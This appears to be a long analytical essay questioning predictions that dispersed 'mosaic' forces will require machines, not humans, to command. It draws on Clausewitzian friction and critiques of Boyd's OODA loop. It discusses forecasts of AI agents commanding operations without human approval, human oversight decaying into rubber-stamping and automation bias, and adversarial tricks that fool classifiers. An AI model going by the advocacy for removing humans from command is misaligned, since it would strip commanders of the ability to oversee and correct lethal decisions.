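# The Skeptical Case That Coordination Demands Will Not Force Automated Military Command

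## The argument that dispersed forces will need machines in command

Armed forces distinguish command from control. Command means choosing aims, setting tasks, accepting risk and approving plans, and whoever commands answers for the result. Control means directing and adjusting forces to carry out those decisions. Software already does much of the work of control. Over the past decade, a number of American officers, strategists and technologists have predicted that machines will have to command as well. They argue that future forces will consist of so many small, scattered units, acting so fast, that human commanders and their staffs will not be able to coordinate them.

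Skeptics reject this prediction. If it holds, a government that wants people to direct its wars may lose that option, because a rival that put machines in command would win. By most accounts of what command is for, that would be a considerable loss. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), a policy group's paper, describes command as the means by which people cope with fog, fear and uncertainty in war and apply imagination, courage and morality to it.

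### Mosaic warfare

In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, set out the idea of mosaic warfare, which means fighting with many small units that a commander can recombine during an operation. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a DARPA-sponsored report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, developed the idea in detail.

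Today the US Navy might send three destroyers as a group. Each carries its own sensors, command post and weapons, so it can find and strike a target alone. In one example, Clark and colleagues would replace this group with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels that each do only one or two jobs, such as carrying a radar, a jammer or missiles. The frigate's crew could pair any sensor with any weapon, and change the pairing during the operation. The steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, which soldiers call a kill chain, would then be spread across several vessels.

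Dispersed forces are attractive partly because small uncrewed vessels cost less and partly because they confuse the enemy. Destroyers are so expensive that a navy owns few of them and has to protect each one, which makes their movements easier to predict. A commander can risk a cheap uncrewed vessel on a feint. An enemy watching the dispersed group has trouble telling which vessels matter and what they are about to do. Clark and colleagues wanted to keep the destroyers, which they thought better suited to long patrols and to reassuring allies. In their planning, they moved 10 percent of future procurement money into small units, enough to buy more than $100 billion worth.

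This flexibility requires more decisions. Suppose the frigate has eight uncrewed vessels with it and the commander has four tasks. If each unit works on one task, *n* units and *k* tasks allow *k*<sup>*n*</sup> assignments. The commander could assign three destroyers to the four tasks in 4³ = 64 ways, and the frigate and its eight vessels in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways. The number of pairs that might have to share data or stay out of each other's way rises from 3 to 36. These figures overstate the burden on a sensible staff, because most of the assignments would be foolish and no planner would look at them one by one. But the staff has to choose again whenever a vessel sinks, drops out of contact or takes on a new role.

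### The command process proposed in 2020

Clark and colleagues thought that commanders would struggle to manage such a force with today's methods, so they designed a new process for it. For example, the commander on the frigate might want a coastal radar silenced while other vessels keep watch on a strait. The commander enters both tasks through a computer interface, along with an estimate of the enemy's size and capability. The software lists units it can currently reach, keeping the list short enough for one person to manage, and the commander picks which of them may take part.

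The software then offers the tasks to the units, which "bid" for them. Each bid includes the unit's distance, speed, condition, payload and likelihood of success. Clark and colleagues compare the method to a ride-sharing application. The software assembles possible kill chains from the bids, runs them through simulations and proposes one or more courses of action, each listing the units for every task, their tactics and their movements. The commander and staff check the proposals against their strategy and their superiors' guidance. If none fits, the commander changes the tasks and runs the system again. Once the commander has chosen, human staff send out the orders, though Clark and colleagues expected the software to take over that step eventually. The units then act on their own, estimate where the others are if they lose contact, and report when they finish or meet something unexpected.

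Clark and colleagues call this "human command and machine control". A person decides what to attempt and which plan to accept, and the machine matches units to tasks. The researchers also describe a system that would determine the tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plan, but only as a contrast to their proposal.

They also saw drawbacks to human review, which they said puts a "natural upper limit" on how many tasks a commander can manage. Units may move out of position, lose contact or be destroyed while the commander deliberates, and every rerun of the system loses some of the speed the design was meant to gain. They accepted these drawbacks because they expected the delay to be much shorter than that of ordinary staff planning. They called the benefits of the approach largely theoretical and ran three wargames to begin testing them.

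### Three levels of automation

Much of the public argument fails to distinguish between forms of automation that give machines very different amounts of authority. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a spectrum that starts with analytic tools that aggregate data and detect patterns. Three points on such a spectrum matter for the question of command.

| Level | Who sets the tasks | Who matches units to tasks | Who approves the plan |
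|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A human | A human, with software that finds, sorts or recommends | A human |
| Machine control | A human | A machine | A human |
| Automated command | A machine | A machine | A machine |

Decision support is already in use. A writer in Asia Times who ran experiments at Marine Corps University found that even basic language models sped up staff estimates and added planning options, while a person still gave the orders. The 2020 proposal belongs in the middle row, and the prediction that skeptics dispute concerns the bottom row.

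### Writers who go further

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, published an article called "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) reported on the article's vignettes of autonomous swarms that decide in real time without people. In an extract later published in the magazine FORCE, Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. In their account, humans would still give broad inputs, but machines would plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of decisions with no further instruction. A commander would no longer read and approve the plan before it was carried out.

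Three essays published in September 2024 by Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue that a military should want to remove people from command. The first, *Meat Versus Machines* in War Room, attacks the belief that human intuition gives people a lasting edge. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, it argues that expert intuition is trustworthy where the environment is regular, practice is frequent and feedback is quick and clear. War seldom meets any of these conditions. Machines would have to learn from the same irregular record, but Hill and Gerras reply that newer systems need less data and can survive their mistakes.

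Their second essay makes the more damaging argument, because it holds even if human judgment is better. Hill and Gerras (2024) compare an officer in a fast decision system to a worker on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They cite an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system that picks bombing targets, and who reported spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. At that rate, one person clears 180 decisions an hour. If 240 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 every hour, and the later decisions rest on older and older information. Hill and Gerras argue that people under that pressure improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The machine then in effect begins to decide, even though a human remains formally in charge.

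This is a serious objection to the 2020 design, because Clark and colleagues expected commanders to accept the machine's proposals more readily as they gained confidence in it. But the evidence comes from the approval of individual targets, and Hill and Gerras do not show that decisions about aims and plans also arrive by the hundred every hour. Even when decisions come more slowly, approving an unexplained machine plan might require a commander to stake thousands of lives on a strategy that goes against all their training and experience. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether a commander would do this.

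In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that artificial intelligence will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles. He argues that a nation will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", where they approve actions, or even "on the loop", where they watch and can step in. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. He thinks a delay would matter little, because the US military has the training data to build a near equivalent for war alone.

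Lacey describes thousands of swarms, each of thousands of drones, commanded by software agents at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones on the first, a tactical agent reassigns some of the rest. If losses in the Taiwan Strait grow too heavy, an operational agent may exercise command in the full sense by pulling forces from other regions or abandoning the operation there. Humans give their input beforehand in a statement of the commander's intent, which may run to tens of thousands of pages and is the only order the machine receives.

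He offers this as a plausible scenario and has no trial of such a force to support it. He also makes substantial concessions. He says people should still decide whether to start a war, though defenses must be able to respond without them. He accepts that the systems may fail in situations outside their training, and that soldiers will have to fight on the ground if the loser of the opening battles refuses to give in.

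Not every advocate of military AI wants machines in command. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, wants the Pentagon to treat AI agents as subordinates that can act within a commander's intent when cut off from headquarters. But he insists that a human commander must own every authority and risk. He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and hold back from lethal force.

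### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the full argument. Together, their claims amount to five premises, which should imply that militaries will have to automate command.

1. Dispersion multiplies coordination. The arithmetic of the frigate and its vessels supports this, and so does ordinary experience, since every added unit needs a task, a route and some way of not colliding with the rest. Proponents of mosaic warfare regard the extra combinations as the main benefit of the design.

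2. Humans cannot absorb the extra coordination. Clark, in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a 2021 symposium, judges the present staff-run process too slow, and short of the capacity to combine large numbers of small units as missions change. He expects hurried staffs to fall back on habit, which an enemy can predict. Commanders have a fixed number of hours and a limited span of attention, and adding staff officers creates more people to coordinate.

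3. Faster decisions win. A force that acts first can strike a launcher before it moves, or present its enemy with a new problem before the enemy has dealt with the last. In missile defense the time available may be seconds. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, put the general claim bluntly in a remark that Hill and Gerras (2024) quote in their third essay: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

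4. Machines can do the work in war. Progress has been very quick. Nichols notes that in 2023 the best models had even odds of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes, and that by August 2026 the figure had passed 16 hours, the most that the testing group METR can reliably measure. He also records that one recent model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six and failed twice at a task that takes ten seconds. According to Lacey's essay in Small Wars Journal, the targeting system Smart Maven made targeting five times faster, and the addition of Anthropic's model Claude brought another tenfold gain, which allowed more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. Those numbers, about 340 strikes a day, concern finding and hitting targets. They are weaker evidence about choosing aims.

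5. Rivalry punishes those who hold back. Hill and Gerras think that Russia and China have particular reasons to press on: shrinking populations, rulers who distrust their own officers, and fear of an American lead. American policy already has the tone of a race. The Department of War (2026), as the US defense department now calls itself, told its leaders in a January memorandum that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", that is, AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The speed in question is mainly that of adopting new models, and the memorandum orders AI agents for battle management and decision support, not automated command. It does show how a government that believes itself in a race comes to discount the risks of going fast.

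The conclusion depends on all five premises, so a skeptic can grant several and still reject it. A skeptic may accept that dispersion multiplies coordination but hold that subordinate headquarters and standing procedures handle most of the extra work. Accepting that staffs will need a great deal of software leads only to machine control, where Clark and colleagues stopped. Automated command follows only if human approval is the step that holds the force back and the delay does more harm than the approval does good. A skeptic can also concede that seconds decide some engagements, and let machines shoot down incoming missiles within limits that people set beforehand, without agreeing that a machine should decide whether to abandon the Taiwan Strait. But pointing to a human signature on every order will not be enough, because if Hill and Gerras are right about the conveyor belt, people can keep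 signing orders they no longer have time to read.

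## Friction and the value of a faster decision

The prediction that machines will have to command rests partly on the claim that faster decisions win. That claim assumes that forces mostly carry out what a commander decides. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz explained why they often do not. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He used the word friction for whatever separates real war from war on paper.

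Clausewitz compares war to a traveler who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before night. At the next station there are no fresh horses, or only bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, and the traveler is glad to arrive late at a miserable inn. None of these obstacles was serious by itself. An army meets many more of them because it consists of individuals, and even the least important soldier in a battalion can delay the rest. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general. Friction can occur anywhere in an army, whereas in a machine it is limited to a few points that an engineer can find.

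Clausewitz thought that danger and physical exertion were the greatest causes of friction. Another was bad information, since most reports in war are contradictory, false or doubtful. An inexperienced officer is lucky if the reports conflict, because he will then examine them more closely. Clausewitz worried more about false reports that support one another until urgency forces a decision that soon turns out to be folly. He concluded that only an army's experience of war reduces all this friction, and that peacetime exercises are a weak substitute.

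### Why better technology may not remove friction

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who flew over North Vietnam, argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that modern technology will not make Clausewitz's account of friction obsolete. He traces friction to three sources. People have physical and mental limits. The information a commander needs is scattered across many places and people, and nobody can collect it all in time. Combat is also nonlinear, so small differences can grow into large ones and make the outcome impossible to calculate in advance.

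His main evidence comes from the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The American-led coalition had stealth aircraft, satellites and guided bombs, and won easily, but it still had a great deal of friction. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the strikes planned for the F-117 stealth aircraft. Some bombers turned back because they could not find their refueling tankers. Many crews had little idea what their headquarters was trying to achieve from one day to the next.

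Watts also argues that friction has hardly diminished. He judges that the gap in friction between winner and loser was about as wide in 1991 as when Germany overran France in 1940. The evidence for this is much weaker, since it consists of two lopsided campaigns that he chose for their similarity, and he acknowledges that nobody has a scale for measuring friction as a whole.

Advocates of automation could also object that Watts has people in mind throughout. A drone does not get tired or frightened, so a force of machines would escape what Clausewitz considered the two greatest causes of friction. Such a force might well suffer less friction from those causes, but it would still face scattered information, bad weather, broken equipment and an enemy trying to mislead it.

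### Where deciding faster helps

A commander decides using information that is partly wrong. Subordinates may misunderstand the order, and tired people with failing equipment then have to carry it out against an enemy who reacts. Deciding faster helps with one of these problems, because the information has less time to go out of date.

A faster decision can matter a great deal when the target can move. Suppose a missile truck can drive at 40 kilometers an hour in any direction. Half an hour after a drone spots it, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. After one minute, it must be within about 700 meters, an area of roughly 1.4 square kilometers. If the commander already knows the truck is a target and a weapon is within reach, cutting the decision from thirty minutes to one may determine whether the strike succeeds.

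A faster decision helps much less if the information behind it is wrong. In 1991 the coalition set out to destroy Iraq's nuclear program, but Watts reports that by the last days of the war it had identified fewer than half of the program's sites. Approving each strike faster would not have added the unidentified sites to the target list.

More time does not guarantee a better response. In December 1941, American commanders in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft attacked them too. They were slow to react, partly because they wrongly believed that Japanese fighters could not reach them from Formosa, now Taiwan.

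The ground offensive of 1991 is a more mixed case. The plan held back the coalition's heaviest units for a day. Less than five hours after the offensive began, reports of demolitions in Kuwait City suggested that the Iraqis were about to leave, and the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, moved the heavy attack forward to that afternoon. An earlier start might have trapped more of the Iraqi army. But that evening one of his corps commanders, Frederick Franks, halted until daybreak, which was not what Schwarzkopf intended. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading units were, and parts of Iraq's Republican Guard escaped. A faster decision at headquarters could have saved some hours at the start, but it would not have made Franks do what Schwarzkopf wanted.

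### A worked example

A hypothetical plan has ten steps that must all succeed, such as a drone finding the target, a message getting through, and an aircraft taking off. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

If the commander approves the plan in one minute instead of thirty, the operation starts 29 minutes sooner, but its chance of success is still about 35 percent because none of the ten steps has become more reliable. Better maintenance or training that raised each step's reliability to 95 percent would raise the chance of success to about 60 percent.

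In practice, steps are seldom independent. One storm can ground both the drone and the aircraft. When failures cluster like this, the plan may succeed more than 35 percent of the time, but when it fails, more steps tend to fail together. The example also leaves out two ways speed might help. It assumes that delay makes no step harder, although delay does make the missile truck harder to strike, and that nobody tries again after a failure.

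### The promise to lift the fog of war

In the 1990s some American officers and analysts expected technology to correct commanders' mistaken pictures of the battlefield. William Owens, an admiral who served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to link sensors and weapons so that commanders could track most or all military objects in a block of land, sea and air 200 nautical miles on each side. Watts also quotes a Washington study group that in 1993 predicted information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy", delivered in minutes or seconds and denied to the enemy. Fighting with linked sensors and weapons became known as network-centric warfare.

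Sensors of this kind could be very effective. In January 1991 a radar aircraft detected at least two Iraqi brigades moving south through Kuwait at night, and air attacks stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. The brigades were large formations on open roads and were easy to identify.

Critics say the larger promise failed. Bolton, in *Modifying Situational Awareness*, complains that the US Army's digital command systems show only the positions of its own forces with certainty, yet present the whole picture so authoritatively that they invite action before analysis. Nieboer, in *'Game-Changer'*, a Naval War College paper, blames the same period for a military culture that demands certainty, micromanages and copes badly with surprise. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, recalls another critic's remark that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war.

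These are mostly officers' and analysts' judgments, not measurements, and Owens continued to disagree with them. But the Pentagon retreated from the strongest version of the promise. Its planning document *Joint Vision 2020* accepted that nobody could eliminate the basic sources of friction, and aimed instead to leave the enemy with more of it.

### Friction that AI may add

Hughes, an Air Force pilot, expects AI to make the fog of war worse, partly because machines make unfamiliar mistakes. People guess at one another's intentions by imagining what they would want in the other's place, whereas a machine works from patterns in its data. He describes a RAND Corporation wargame in which one side pulled back to calm a crisis. The human players on both sides understood the gesture, but the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. The game predates today's AI models,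 which may not repeat that error. Still, officers who have learned how their colleagues tend to go wrong would have to learn the typical mistakes of each new machine.

Machines also give an enemy new targets for deception. Hughes cites researchers who fooled a driverless car with a few strips of tape on a stop sign, and others who got an image classifier to label a toy turtle a rifle. Developers can fix the flaws they know about, but an enemy will look for others and has good reason to keep them secret until it needs them. Watts had already warned that reliance on digital networks would give a skilled enemy more opportunities for subtle manipulation.

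The errors may also spread further. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that commanders who all rely on similar models will share the same blind spots. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Ten human staffs who misread a feint will probably do so in different ways, and one of them may notice the mistake, whereas ten copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake.

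An essay in War on the Rocks argues that as more decision-makers depend on one another, and therefore on outside communications, the whole network becomes more exposed to fog and friction. This exposure is built into a dispersed force, because its vessels must pass data to one another to complete a strike.

*Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner, 2024) argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others and perhaps adding new ones. The evidence supports this cautious view better than the claim that AI will increase friction overall, which it does not establish.

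### Whether friction is an argument for speed

Advocates of faster command can reply that friction affects both sides and hurts the slower one more. Watts agrees with much of this. He thinks the difference in friction between the two sides matters more than the amount on either side, and he proposes the time each side takes to decide as a partial measure of that difference. By his account, the Germans in May 1940 were soon so far ahead of the Allies that they were like a chess player who gets two moves for each of the opponent's. He sees at least as large an advantage for the coalition's ground forces in 1991. Human commanders achieved this advantage in both campaigns, and the losing side had also misjudged where the main attack would come. The two campaigns show that a side can gain a decisive lead in speed without automating command, though they don't show how a human staff would fare against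 a machine.

Advocates can also argue that fast replanning is the best remedy for friction, and the ten-step plan supports them. Suppose the force can try each step a second time if the first attempt fails. Each step then works 99 percent of the time, and the chance that all ten succeed rises from 35 percent to about 90 percent. Quick decisions help the force try again before the opportunity passes, but the commander must also learn that the first attempt failed and still have the means for a second. If both attempts rely on the same mistaken view of the situation, the second will probably fail too.

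Clark and colleagues criticize network-centric warfare for assuming more clarity and control than commanders will have, and say their mosaic force "embraces the fog and friction inherent in military conflict". They would disperse its units and cut radio emissions to give the enemy a less accurate picture of the battlefield. A mosaic force needs more links to work than a destroyer does, but it also has more spares if a radar vessel sinks.

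Friction therefore affects prediction most. The less a commander can foresee, the less useful a detailed plan is, and the more it helps to notice failures and adjust quickly. This is a problem for Lacey's forecast of automated war, which relies on a statement of intent written beforehand. Friction also limits how much a commander should trust simulated kill chains, because their results depend on assumptions about how reliably each step will work.

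Friction also limits the value of speed, but only in some situations. Waiting usually increases doubt about where a known target has gone, but it may bring a report that corrects a mistake about what the target is or what the enemy intends. Hughes cites the American missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as examples of how short decision times can lead to unintended attacks.

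Many of the decisions that friction makes urgent are fairly small, such as finding a replacement for a lost vessel. Machine control, in which a person still approves the plan, can handle these. If that approval took too long, the commander could authorize substitutions in advance, within set limits, while still choosing the tasks. To justify automated command, advocates would have to show that the choice of tasks often cannot wait for a person, and that a machine would not simply act sooner on the same wrong information.

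## Boyd's OODA loop and the claim that the faster side wins

Writers who say that faster decisions win wars are usually thinking of John Boyd, the American fighter pilot who devised the OODA loop. Boyd (1927–1997) flew F-86 Sabre jets in the last months of the Korean War, taught air combat at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, and worked on the designs of the F-15 and F-16. After he retired in 1975, he spent years reading military history and preparing briefings based on it. Air University Press collected the briefings after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018).

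### From the cockpit to whole armies

The air war in Korea puzzled Boyd. He believed that Sabres had shot down about eleven Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, yet the MiG climbed and accelerated better, and on paper the two aircraft were roughly equal. He attributed the Sabre's success to its bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch maneuvers more quickly. A Sabre pilot could turn one way, wait for the MiG to follow, and reverse before the MiG pilot had adjusted. Boyd once said that the loop came from flight tests of two prototype fighters in the 1970s, but Korea became his best-known example of it.

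He then extended the theory from one pilot's next few seconds to an army's next few weeks. On one slide he recommends "a faster tempo or rhythm" than the enemy's and, ideally, getting inside the enemy's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By this he meant changing the situation so quickly and unpredictably that the enemy's picture of it is always out of date, until confusion sets in and the enemy's forces stop working together. His examples, on the next slide, are the German defeat of France in 1940, the Sabre against the MiG, and an Israeli raid of 1976.

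Armed forces quickly adopted the OODA loop. According to Hammond, a retired Air Force colonel taught maneuver warfare to every new Marine officer for five years, and commanders and news anchors credited the 1991 victory over Iraq to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle". The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, as quoted in the essay *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, presents Boyd as arguing that the side which consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows each time. By 2011, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in*, the loop was "everywhere" in American doctrine and planning, including network-centric warfare. The idea was later applied to AI. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) describes a conventional view that people working with AI will act faster than their opponents and so gain a decisive advantage.

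### Speed or orientation

In this popular version, two sides run the same four-step cycle and the quicker one wins. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer whose doctoral thesis became the standard study of Boyd, thinks this leaves out most of the theory. In *Science, Strategy and War* (2005), he highlights the many sources of Boyd's ideas, from military history to evolutionary biology, and the importance Boyd gave to orientation and adaptation.

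Orientation is how people make sense of what they observe. Boyd thought it depended on inherited traits, culture, past experience and unfolding events. It also influences what people notice. A general who is sure the main attack will come from the north will interpret new reports based on that assumption, and getting the reports sooner will not help until he doubts it.

Boyd drew the loop only once, near the end of his life. *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020) explains that the drawing has orientation at the center and a path running from it straight to action, so it is not a simple circle. Boyd thought well-trained people act along this path most of the time, without stopping to make an explicit decision. For example, a pilot who has practiced a maneuver hundreds of times sees the opening and turns.

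Richards also claims that Boyd never said going around the loop faster gave a decisive advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the slide recommending a faster tempo. But Boyd's slides also recommend stretching out the enemy's time, for example by distorting what the enemy observes, and Hammond notes that Boyd valued knowing when to slow down. The popular version has a real basis in Boyd's work but leaves out much of his advice beyond moving faster.

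### Whether headquarters decide in loops

Jim Storr, a British officer, doubts that military organizations go through a loop. In a passage that Richards reproduces from Osinga's thesis, Storr says that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so a full loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions reacted far faster in the 1991 Gulf War and other operations. He argues that they could do so because headquarters observe, orient and act all the time and make decisions only occasionally. He calls the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed".

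Richards replies that Boyd never described a strict sequence in his briefings, so Storr's calculation does not apply to the later drawing of the loop. The calculation does weaken the popular version. When the stages overlap, a division can react in less time than the stages take in total, and halving the time for one stage need not halve the division's total response time.

Storr also questions whether the loop describes fighter pilots. A reader's comment on Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* quotes Storr's book *The Human Face of War*, which reports that the biographies of aces show almost no repeated cycling and that the aces sensed the situation intuitively and acted at once. Beakley, who writes from his own combat experience, answers that all four steps still occur, but almost simultaneously, because most air combat lasts only seconds. He adds that most pilots shot down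 in Vietnam never saw the aircraft that hit them. This supports Boyd's emphasis on seeing first, but it fits poorly with the idea of two competing cycles, because the losing pilot had not yet begun one.

The record of Erich Hartmann, the German pilot whose 352 official victories are the most in history, supports the same conclusion. Stephen Robinson, an Australian Army Reserve officer and historian, describes Hartmann's method as a way to avoid dogfights. Hartmann spotted an enemy, judged whether he could surprise him, attacked from close range and broke away. If the enemy had seen him, he waited for a better chance, which he called taking a "coffee break".

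Other critics accept the loop for air combat but doubt that it works on a larger scale. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites James Hasik and Storr for the complaint that the loop adds little to strategy in nuclear crises, civil wars or insurgencies. In the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman argue that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem. They propose a different model for strategy that begins with discovery and design.

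### Disputed evidence from Korea and Germany

Boyd's Korean example is now much weaker. Robinson once accepted the famous 10:1 kill ratio, but in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* he attributes it to wartime propaganda. One historian he cites found that the US Air Force did not record a combat loss if a Sabre got back to base, even if it never flew again. By 1952 the Air Force also accepted gun-camera film as evidence of a kill when nobody had seen the MiG go down. Recent estimates of the true ratio range from about 1.1:1 to 8.2:1.

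The historians Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson put the Sabres' overall kill ratio at about 5.8:1. The ratio was only 1.4:1 against two elite Soviet divisions, but about 9:1 against all other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units. The MiG pilots in both groups flew the same type of aircraft, so the Sabre's canopy and controls can't account for the gap, and pilot skill is a much better explanation.

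Robinson lists other causes that had little to do with decision cycles. American pilots waited above Chinese airfields and attacked MiGs as they took off or landed. Some MiGs went into fatal spins at high speed because of a design flaw, without a Sabre firing at them. American pilots sometimes escaped out to sea, where the Soviets were not allowed to follow because they were keeping their part in the war secret.

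A defender of Boyd could reply that training and experience are part of orientation, so the theory predicts that the better-trained side will win. That is a fair reading of the later drawing, but it makes the theory hard to test, because after any battle one can say that the winner was better oriented. The defender would also have to give up the claim that the Sabre pilots won because their aircraft let them complete the cycle faster.

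Robinson's 2021 book *The Blind Strategist* criticizes the evidence Boyd drew from German armored warfare. Boyd became interested in the subject through work on the A-10 attack aircraft, when its designers consulted former German tank commanders and dive-bomber pilots. He later studied generals such as Erich von Manstein and Friedrich von Mellenthin, and the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart. Robinson argues that these sources misled him because the generals were defending their reputations after a lost war and Liddell Hart was promoting his own theories.

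If Robinson is right, Germany still defeated France in six weeks, but the reason becomes uncertain. A general who says his tempo paralyzed the enemy may be describing what happened, or he may be taking credit for good luck and French mistakes.

### Different rhythms at different levels

A squad leader under fire acts in seconds, while a corps commander directing tens of thousands of soldiers may need days to carry out a decision and see the result. In a passage Johnson quotes, Boyd wrote that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole force loses its cohesion.

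According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, a military that imposes a single tempo on every level must either try to speed up its top headquarters or make its lower units wait. To keep up with the squads, the headquarters needs far more frequent and detailed reports. Its staff then has to sort through them and resolve the contradictions before anyone can agree on a common picture, so the extra information slows the headquarters down.

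The essay gives the air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions, as an example. Preparing one took 24 hours in the Vietnam War but 72 to 96 hours in the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 air war over Kosovo, despite much better computers. The campaigns differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. In a second example, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the commander of the leading army division said he stayed 24 hours ahead of what his superiors knew and of the orders they sent him.

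Advocates of automation have a good answer to part of this. If the bottleneck at the top is a staff with more reports than it can read, software that reads them all in seconds would remove it. Lacey also imagines a separate software agent for each level of command, and each agent could work at its own pace.

Faster reading would not make the slower levels fast, though. A corps commander who sends a division around the enemy's flank can't know whether the move has worked until the division arrives, and no computer can save the time the division takes to get there. If the commander changes the plan every ten minutes in the meantime, most of the changes will rest on very little new evidence.

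Automated sorting also gives the enemy something to deceive. *The Strategy Bridge* describes how headquarters sift reports by matching them to patterns they expect. In Kosovo, Serbian forces reportedly used decoy vehicles and imitated radar with microwave ovens. NATO briefers claimed that the alliance had destroyed nearly a third of Serbia's heavy forces there, but *Newsweek* later reported that Serbia had lost only 14 tanks and about 20 artillery pieces. If NATO had gone through the loop faster with the same false reports, it would have attacked more decoys.

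### Deciding twice as fast

Suppose two brigades can each attack only once a day, because their troops need the rest of the time to move and resupply. Brigade A revises its plan every 6 hours and Brigade B every 12. Over four days A makes 16 revisions and B makes 8, but each carries out four attacks, so deciding twice as fast doesn't let A attack more often.

Brigade A still gains something, because its plans use more recent information. Suppose both brigades are trying to attack an enemy headquarters that moves about once a day at unpredictable times, and an attack fails if the headquarters has moved since the brigade last revised its plan. If an attack is equally likely to start at any point between revisions, A's attacks succeed about 88 percent of the time and B's about 79 percent, so deciding twice as fast improves A's results by about an eighth.

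The gain is much larger if the headquarters moves about every two hours. A, the faster side, then succeeds 32 percent of the time and B 17 percent. Speed helps most when the situation changes faster than the plan, which happens more often to a missile crew than to a theater commander.

Revisions can also do harm. If half of them send the troops in a new direction, and turning around takes three hours each time, A loses 24 hours over the four days and B loses 12. A's 24 hours are the time it needed for one of its four attacks. A sensible commander would avoid this by changing the plan only when the benefit outweighed the disruption, but would then make less use of the extra speed.

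### What a defender of Boyd can keep

Relative tempo has clearly mattered in some battles. In August 1945 the Soviet Union defeated Japanese forces in Manchuria in 11 days, over an area the size of western Europe. Boyd considered this a model of operating inside an enemy's loop. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, agrees, but attributes the Japanese paralysis to mistaken perceptions as well as Soviet speed. The Soviets also had far more troops and guns, so the campaign can't show how much speed alone achieved. In air combat, the pilot who sees first and acts first often wins. Robinson thinks the loop remains valuable, although he doubts that it explains the Korean results.

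Johnson defends the loop as an analogy for how people cope with uncertainty, and uses it to argue against automating command. He thinks machines are good at narrow, repetitive tasks with good data, such as recognizing images or planning logistics. He wants people to keep handling orientation, which requires an understanding of politics, culture and the enemy's intentions. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to link sensors and forces across all the services, seeks a decision cycle faster than the enemy's. Johnson criticizes the plan for seeking this speed without considering the strategic consequences.

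Johnson's judgment of the technology is dated. He wrote about systems that had mastered the video game StarCraft II and simulated dogfights, and the later progress that Nichols describes makes it less safe to assume that machines can't handle unfamiliar problems. His warning about the division of labor has held up better. He doubts that militaries can keep analysis by machines clearly separate from judgment by people, because people under stress tend to defer to the machine. Software that chooses which reports a commander sees has already done some of the orienting. By this argument, even decision support can take over part of command while a person still makes every formal decision.

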